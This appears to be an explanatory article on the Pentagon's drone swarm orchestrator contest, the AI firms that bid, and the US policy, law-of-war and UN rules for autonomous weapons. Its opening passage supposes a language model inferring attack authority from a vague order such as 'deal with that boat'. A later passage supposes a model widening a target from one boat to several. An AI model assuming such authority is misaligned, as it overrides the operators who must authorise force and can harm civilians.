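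Strachan also worries that language models will guess when an order is vague. He argues that people must state and limit any authority they give the software, and be able to take it back, rather than let it infer what it may do. That is a good principle for a contest that ends in "launch to termination". An operator who says "deal with that boat" has not clearly authorised an attack, and the software shouldn't decide that they have.

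### Who entered, and on what terms

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of entrants. Most of the names come from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people and on documents it reviewed. Jaspreet Singh of Reuters wrote about one of these reports, which Reuters could not independently verify. OpenAI and Google have confirmed parts of Bloomberg's reporting about them.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered together, and the Pentagon chose them as one of a handful of competitors. Manson reports that they expected to work on the entire project. This is a change for their owner, Elon Musk, who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 and has argued for a ban on offensive weapons that choose their own targets without meaningful human control.

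OpenAI took a narrower role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that two defence companies working with OpenAI, Applied Intuition and one it did not name, had won places in the trial. OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have any authority over targets.

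An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bids used the company's open-source technology. This probably means models that anyone can download, which suits a contest that may require software to run without the cloud. But a company can't easily monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. OpenAI said it would ensure that any use followed its policies, though in practice it would depend heavily on its partners to comply.

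Anthropic also applied to the drone swarm contest, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. The company objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, Anthropic proposed using its model Claude to translate a commander's intent into instructions and to coordinate a fleet of drones. Claude would not choose targets or make weapons decisions. Anthropic also wanted to work with the Pentagon on research into how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely.

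Anthropic reportedly thought its proposal stayed within its limits because a person could still monitor the swarm and stop it. That would put a person on the loop instead of in it, so this was a fairly permissive reading of those limits. Perhaps surprisingly, given the dispute, Anthropic was also offering to do more than OpenAI, whose technology would not have coordinated the drones.

The Pentagon did not select Anthropic, and Bloomberg could not find out why. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The dispute behind that order may have caused the rejection, but the order itself came too late to be the cause, because the Pentagon had already chosen competitors by mid-February. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that the Pentagon later declared Anthropic a "supply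 chain risk" and that Anthropic sued.

Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal required "human responsibility for the use of force". A commander can be responsible for an attack without having seen it, so requiring human responsibility is weaker than requiring human approval.

Google won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, but on 11 February, 17 days after applications closed, it told the government it was withdrawing. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints Bloomberg's report, describes internal records that mention an ethics review before the decision. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A Google spokesperson later said the company had "decided not to pursue a bid", which is hard to reconcile with reports that the Pentagon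 had accepted its bid.

Despite its withdrawal, Google still does military work. In April it extended access to its Gemini models to the Pentagon's classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The company told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to its models was different from developing special ones for it. The two involve different work for Google's engineers, but the distinction may matter less to the people the technology is used against, since the Pentagon could have another contractor adapt the model.

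Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and governments, was another of the Pentagon's choices, though Bloomberg didn't describe its role. (Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that xAI was the only leading AI lab bidding in its own right. The later reports about Anthropic and Google show that this was wrong.)

OpenAI's limit, like the similar one that some defence officials want, still allows a partner's software to find and attack targets. The public can learn from it what OpenAI is willing to build, but very little about how much a human operator will decide.

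A language model that translates orders can also affect who gets hit, even if it has no authority over targets. Suppose an operator orders an attack on "the boat west of the pier" and the model changes this to "the boats west of the pier." The targeting software could then follow its instruction correctly and attack three boats instead of one. A person checking the translation might catch the error if they had time to read it.

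### The contest since January

Nobody appears to have reported which companies passed which sprint. In April, Bloomberg still listed OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among the companies the Pentagon had picked, but did not report how they were doing.

The latest news is from 19 November 2026, when the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme but did not explain what that meant. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon will publish the results when the contest is complete. As of early December, no winner, award or test score seems to be public.

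The contest is running late. Six months from the first selections would have ended around August, but in November the Pentagon still spoke of completing it in the future. The software could have done worse than the organisers hoped, but there are more ordinary explanations. Bloomberg's sources had said that progress through the phases would depend on the participants' success and interest, and tests with real boats and aircraft are easy to postpone.

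Different people also seem to be in charge. DIU and DAWG spoke for the contest in January. In November, the Pentagon quoted Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who is chief operating officer of both Project Agincourt and the office that manages unmanned systems. He said a team under Major Zack Laser was leading the work. Between the two announcements, Hegseth created an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It is unclear whether the new command will take over the orchestrator programme.

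Strasiser said the software would "cut operator workload", so the staffing problem is still central. He also said the programme puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations", but neither statement makes clear whether the operator will approve each attack.

### Did Scout AI take part?

Scout AI's product has the same name as the contest, and the company released its film five weeks after the launch, so readers might naturally assume that the product was an entry.

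No public source appears to confirm that Scout AI entered the contest. Bloomberg's reports on the contest don't mention the company, and the Pentagon named no companies in November. But Bloomberg never claimed to have a full list, so Scout AI may have entered without anyone reporting it. It may also have applied and failed, or never applied.

The film came out on 18 February, more than three weeks after applications had closed and after the Pentagon had made its choices, so it was too late to win Scout AI a place. The company could have used the Pentagon's term just because military buyers would recognise it.

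The filmed demonstration also matches the contest only in part. It ended with an attack, which the contest seems to leave for its final phase. The contest includes boats, and the Navy is one of its sponsors, but Scout AI has not announced a vehicle for the sea.

### What rival products control

Several companies sold software for military drones before Scout AI did. Their advertising can sound much the same, but the products control different things.

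| Product | What the software controls | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Scout AI's Fury | The plan for a group, and the driving or flying of each vehicle that carries a Fury model | Gives an objective and approves the plan |
| Anduril's Lattice | A shared picture of the area, and the tasks that go out to vehicles | Assigns tasks at a high level |
| Shield AI's Hivemind | An aircraft's navigation, route and avoidance of threats | Sets the mission |
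| Auterion's swarm software | Navigation, formation and final approach for a group of drones | Assigns objectives and authorises force |

Lattice is the closest rival to the Fury Orchestrator. Strachan describes it as a command-and-control layer that combines data from many sensors and lets operators give tasks to autonomous systems. He doesn't consider it an orchestrator in the Pentagon's sense, because its operators don't work mainly in plain language. That gap may not last long, since a company with a working task system can put a language model in front of it. Starting with a language model and building a dependable task system behind it is probably harder.

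Hivemind competes more with the Fury models aboard the vehicles. It combines readings from sensors such as infrared cameras and radar into a model of the surroundings, then flies the aircraft without remote control (Mathews, 2025, *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield*). Fury, by contrast, relies mainly on cameras.

Auterion's software, which coordinated the Swarm Forge drones, falls between the two. The Fury Orchestrator's task is less tightly defined, because it is given an objective and has to work out which vehicles to send and what each should do.

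A military could use several of these products together. Strachan suggests that Hivemind, or Palantir's Gotham data platform, could support an orchestrator and receive tasks from it. Primordial Labs, a New Haven company, sells a voice interface for directing drones called Anura. Breaking Defense reports that the company has field-tested voice-operated drones with Army special operators. Scout AI is unusual in wanting to supply both the planner and the driver. This could make the two work together better, but a customer who already has Hivemind or Lattice may want only one of them.

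Shield AI has much stronger evidence than Scout AI that its software can handle jamming. The first V-BAT surveillance drones it sent to Ukraine didn't have Hivemind and couldn't cope when the Russians jammed their radio and GPS signals. The company spent about eight months adding the software. In the summer of 2024, Ukrainian testers tried to bring a V-BAT down with seven jammers over two days. They then sent one on a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace, where it found a Russian air-defence system that Ukrainian forces hit with a rocket. Mathews saw Ukrainian documents that record both tests as successes.

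Two tests are a small sample, but other people ran them, and the second was against a real enemy. Shield AI says its V-BATs flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified over 200 targets. But a V-BAT costs about $1 million, so it can carry sensors and computers that would be too expensive for the cheap, expendable drones the Pentagon wants its orchestrator to direct.

Shield AI had also not yet proved that its Hivemind software could move easily to other companies' machines. It had put Hivemind on a General Atomics combat drone, a Kratos target drone and an Airbus helicopter, but as of December 2025 only in demonstrations that brought in little revenue. Scout AI promises the same flexibility on a wider range of vehicles, with a far smaller staff.

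## Which rules apply to a weapon like this?

Before the US military could field any of these products as a weapon, it would have to apply the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and the law of war. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its policy, but the law of war binds American forces regardless. Neither bans a weapon like the one in Scout AI's film, and in November 2026 governments at the United Nations again put off negotiating a treaty that might ban one.

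### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's policy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator, even if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and home in on targets by itself, but an operator must select the individual target or specific group of targets first.

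The group has to be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type of target. An operator who sends out a drone to destroy any truck of a certain model has therefore not selected a target.

US policy doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the 2012 directive, and the 2023 version doesn't include such a requirement either. Yet in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that keeping a human in the loop had always been the position under the directive (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

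The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is partly reasonable, since a ship's crew may have no time to approve each shot at incoming missiles, while a commander hunting a parked truck usually does. But such a loose standard makes it hard to show that any weapon violates it.

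The testing rules are more specific. They require realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. If the truck drove out of the approved field, the drone couldn't follow it without asking the operator. The directive leaves it to an under secretary to set minimum standards of reliability. It also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. A log of commands would help with the audit, but nobody can fully explain why a model with 100 billion parameters produced one plan rather than another.

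Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, and some non-lethal weapons.

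In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers. It also objects that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Congress has since passed a law on notification of waivers (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA).

It is hard to know how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had gone through it.

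### Would Fury need approval?

The February demonstration probably needed no approval under the directive, which binds the Pentagon's organisations and not private companies. A military test would not yet need the senior review either, because "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. In 2023 a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive did not cover science and technology work. But a prototype that troops use in real operations counts as fielded, so the military can't avoid the review by calling a weapon a prototype.

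If the Army wanted to field Fury as a weapon, the need for a review would depend on how the drone got its target.

| What the people did | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander marked one truck | Semi-autonomous | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| The drone found a truck and a person chose to attack it | Semi-autonomous | No, on the same condition |
| The commander approved an attack on any truck in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
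| The same, with an operator able to stop the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because the attack was not defensive |

Which row applies depends on the wording of the order, whether the commander had a particular truck in mind, and whether anyone confirmed the target. Scout AI hasn't published these facts. An operator's ability to stop the drone would not exempt this mission from review, though it matters a great deal for safety.

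The table's condition about modes could be a problem for any orchestrator, because software that accepts "attack the truck I have marked" may also accept "attack any truck you find". If the Army intended to allow both orders, Fury would need the review even if commanders nearly always gave the first. But the Army could rule out the second. Just Security describes a similar arrangement for Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack but wait for an operator's final decision. The same hardware can therefore fall into either category, depending on how a military chooses to use it.

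The category can also become unclear during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, but 20 minutes later the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Fury's ability to change its plan would make such cases common.

It is also unclear whether the Fury Orchestrator is part of the weapon, since it only sends messages. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of the drone as the weapon, although the decision to strike increasingly happens in the software that commands it. Bondar and Mande, who wrote the paper, want the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

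They are right that a review of the drone alone would miss the planner's mistakes. But they also suggest reviewing any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. It would be better to include only software that selects targets. The Pentagon's dictionary already defines a weapon system to include related equipment, so reviewers could probably include the orchestrator without a new definition.

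### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December no new version seems to be public. The 2023 text is therefore the best guide to the policy, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

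The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promises faster adoption of AI but also systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear accountability. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), the updated directive is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A weapon could do that and still select its own targets if a commander had told it to.

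Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced the role of commanders' judgement. This argument is shrewd when addressed to a defence secretary who wants speed, because a drone that misidentifies trucks can hit trucks belonging to its own side.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and takes the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection shows that the Pentagon won't let a supplier set the limits, but it is weaker evidence about the limits the Pentagon will set for itself.

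Congress could make some of the rules harder to change. In July, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reported a first step toward doing so. Lawmakers were still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

### The same strike on a range and in a town

The law of war applies in armed conflict, so it did not apply when a company blew up a truck in California. Ordinary rules on explosives and aircraft presumably did. But the strike is a useful starting point for examining what the law of war would require if Fury were used in a war.

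Most of the detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its basic targeting rules as binding custom.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. An object can become a military objective through its use, so a civilian pickup is a lawful target when it is carrying rockets but not when it is carrying melons. Identifying the target was easy on the test range, because Scout AI presumably supplied the truck and knew what it was. In a town, two pickups may look identical on a drone's camera, and the information that distinguishes them could be hidden under a tarpaulin or contained in an intelligence report that the drone doesn't have.

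Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Nobody was near the test truck, so there was no civilian harm to weigh. If a drone counted six people close to a truck in a market, the count would be useful but wouldn't settle whether an attack was proportionate. The answer may depend on whether the truck is about to fire rockets at a crowded hospital or is carrying blankets for an enemy unit. It also depends on the commander's knowledge of the wider battle and on a moral judgement for which the law provides no formula.

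Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They have to check the target, choose a method and time that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. A drone could do better here than a frightened soldier, because it can circle until the truck leaves the market, and waiting endangers only the drone. But someone has to design it to wait, and an attack drone with five minutes of battery left must strike soon or lose the chance.

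Finally, states that joined the protocol must review the legality of new weapons, and the Pentagon requires such reviews as a matter of policy. For autonomous weapons, the directive calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding. Reviewers usually consider whether soldiers can aim a weapon at a specific military target and control its effects. Scout AI can retrain Fury after a review, however. Under the directive, a substantial change to the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon can require a new senior review, as can a change in the intended targets or surroundings. If reviewers approved Fury for empty desert, the Army shouldn't treat that as permission to use it in a town.

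### Can software follow the Geneva Conventions?

Scout AI's assurance to TechSpot that its safeguards comply with rules of engagement and the Geneva Conventions combines two quite different tasks.

Rules of engagement are easy to program when they only set boundaries, deadlines or a required approval. Other rules depend on judgement. For example, if a rule allows fire only at someone who shows hostile intent, the software has to tell a man aiming a launcher from a man carrying a pipe.

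The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 mainly protect people who are not fighting or can no longer fight, such as the wounded, medical staff, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. To comply on its own, Fury would have to recognise an ambulance even if its red cross was muddy, and notice that the soldiers beside a truck were wounded or trying to surrender. It would also have to follow the protocol's targeting rules. Its success with an unarmed truck on a test site is no evidence that it can do these things.

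The claim can be read more modestly. The Pentagon's law of war manual takes the view that the law binds people and doesn't require weapons to make legal decisions. On that view, it is the commander, not Fury, who has to understand proportionality, and who must know enough about Fury to judge what will happen after giving the order. This division of labour is sensible as long as the software behaves predictably, but the commander can't have judged a plan that Fury made after the order.

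Scout AI could make a narrower, more credible promise by listing the limits that separate code enforces, the judgements that people make, and the situations in which Fury pauses for human input. Outsiders could test each item.

### Who answers for a wrong strike?

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the headline of Stanciuc (2026), states a common objection to autonomous weapons. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

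This works well when a person has behaved badly. A commander may be guilty of a war crime, and can't blame the software, for sending a drone into a crowded market with orders to attack any truck, knowing it can't tell civilian trucks from military ones.

It works less well when everyone has behaved reasonably. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a real military truck, but the drone, which has passed its tests, hits a family's van instead. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a court would probably not convict the commander for an honest mistake. Command responsibility doesn't easily cover this case either, because it makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, and a drone can't commit a crime. In the example of the scattered tanks, Just Security also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible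 for an unlawful attack.

The state can be responsible under international law for what its forces do, even if no individual is guilty. But the family may not get any money. US law bars most claims against the government over wartime combat or harm abroad. Suing Scout AI would also be difficult, because American courts often protect military contractors that built what the government specified and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

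Honest mistakes with ordinary bombs leave similar gaps, so autonomy didn't create the problem. But it spreads the decisions among more people, including engineers who chose the training data months earlier. The military could reduce the problem without a treaty by naming one officer who answers for each mission, keeping full logs, and paying compensation even when fault isn't proven.

### The UN talks

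Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules by 2026. Delegates met in Geneva in March, and a review conference followed on 16–20 November. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the conference's task as discussing what could form the basis of a future agreement.

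Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on rules, but the conference didn't agree to this. It ran into Saturday 21 November and ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", which seems more accurate.

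Reports differ on who was to blame. Stanciuc writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russia and the United States. ABC News reports that campaigners blamed both, but mostly Russia. The CCW decides by consensus among its 128 members, so one objection would have been enough to block negotiations.

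The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for new binding rules since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the targets, area, duration and scale of use, barring use where civilians are present, and requiring that a person be able to intervene. The ICRC argues that someone who doesn't know exactly what a weapon will hit, or when, can't properly make the judgements the law requires. Militaries can answer that artillery crews often can't see their targets either, although a shell doesn't pick a new target in flight.

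Scout AI's mission might come close to meeting the ICRC's limits, since it was short and the target was a truck, apparently with no civilians nearby. It might still fall short if nobody could have stopped the drone or if its software was too unpredictable. The same mission in a town would not meet the limits.

General rules leave each army to decide how much human control is enough. The best argument for negotiating a treaty now is that limits will be harder to agree on once armies depend on these weapons. Opponents can reply that nobody could check compliance. An inspector who examined an Altius drone might not be able to tell whether its operators always made the final decision, and a software update could quickly remove that step. This is a serious weakness, though much of the law of war also governs conduct that nobody can inspect in advance.

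The United States and Russia have both argued that existing law is enough, since an attack on civilians is illegal whether a person or a program chose the target. The United States has added that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and save civilians, so a broad ban might lead to more deaths. That may be true, but the Pentagon would have to publish test results to show it, and it won't say which weapons it has reviewed. Existing law is also unclear on how long a commander's approval lasts and how far a drone may depart from the approved plan.

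Progress is also difficult because countries don't agree on what they are regulating. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A narrow definition might cover only machines that nobody can supervise or stop, which few armies want, and so exclude Fury.

Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty without the objectors, as other governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, but it still made mines less acceptable and much less common. Such promises can fail under threat, however. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five countries bordering Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided they might need mines and withdrew from the ban.
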